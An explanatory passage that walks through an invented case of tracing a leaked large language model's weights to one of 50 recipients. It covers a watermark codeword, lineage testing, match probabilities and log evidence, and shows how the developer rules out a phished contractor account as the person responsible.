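Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require much stronger proof. A match and a log entry might support a contract claim but not the conviction of the employee whose account appears in the log.

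### An invented case from file to decision

A developer gives 50 recipients a model with 70 billion parameters. Each file is 140 gigabytes and carries a codeword of 16 positions, each holding one of four equally likely symbols. The developer leaves the sealed codebook with a law firm before the first delivery, and every recipient signs for its file's checksum. The developer will treat a match as significant only if the chance of naming an innocent recipient is below 1 in 10,000.

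On September 8, an employee finds a 35-gigabyte model called Osprey on a file-sharing site. Its size suggests a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The developer downloads it, records the checksum and saves the page, which gives an upload date of September 6. It asks the site to keep the uploader's records and then to remove the file. It also asks all 50 recipients to stop deleting logs.

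A lineage test gives Osprey a score of 0.97 against the developer's original, while five unrelated models score almost zero. The developer trained its model from scratch, so the high score can't come from a public model that both were built on.

An examiner without access to the codebook then reads the mark. Fourteen symbols are clear and two are too faint to read. Every readable position shows a single symbol at full strength, so there is no sign that recipients pooled their copies. When the law firm opens the codebook, all 14 readable symbols match recipient 31, a university laboratory. The next-best recipient matches seven.

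The chance that one unrelated recipient would match all 14 symbols is (1/4)¹⁴, or 1 in 268 million. The chance that at least one of 49 unrelated recipients would do so is about 1 in 5.5 million. Fourteen matches and two faint symbols are stronger evidence than 14 matches and two wrong symbols, because a faint symbol does not contradict the match.

Before accusing the laboratory, the developer checks for a mix-up and finds that the checksum the laboratory signed for is the one in the codebook. It also has to consider whether one of its own employees posted the copy. Osprey contains changes that neither the mark nor the rounding explains, and the laboratory had reported fine-tuning its copy on chemistry papers in May. With the laboratory's permission, the examiner compares those changes with the ones in the fine-tuned version and finds a close match. The developer never had that version, so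 its own staff could not have made Osprey from the company's files. The leak must have happened after the fine-tuning in May.

The laboratory's traffic log shows that 140 gigabytes went to a rented server on the night of August 19. The transfer took 19 minutes and used the account of a contractor who maintained the machines. An investigator who relied only on this evidence would blame the contractor.

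The developer shows the laboratory the examiner's report and the log entry, and gives it two weeks to reply. The laboratory answers that the contractor typed a password into a fake login page on August 18 and reported it the next morning, but nobody had disabled the account. The login that night came from a network address the contractor had never used. The laboratory's email system confirms the time of the contractor's report.

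The developer concludes that Osprey came from the laboratory's copy and that the copy left through the contractor's account. An outsider probably took it, but the evidence doesn't identify that person. The developer pauses further deliveries until the laboratory requires a physical security key for every login, and claims the cost of the investigation under the contract. It gives the police the rented server's address and asks a court to order the file-sharing site to reveal the uploader's details. It warns the other 49 recipients about the fake login page without naming the laboratory or the contractor.
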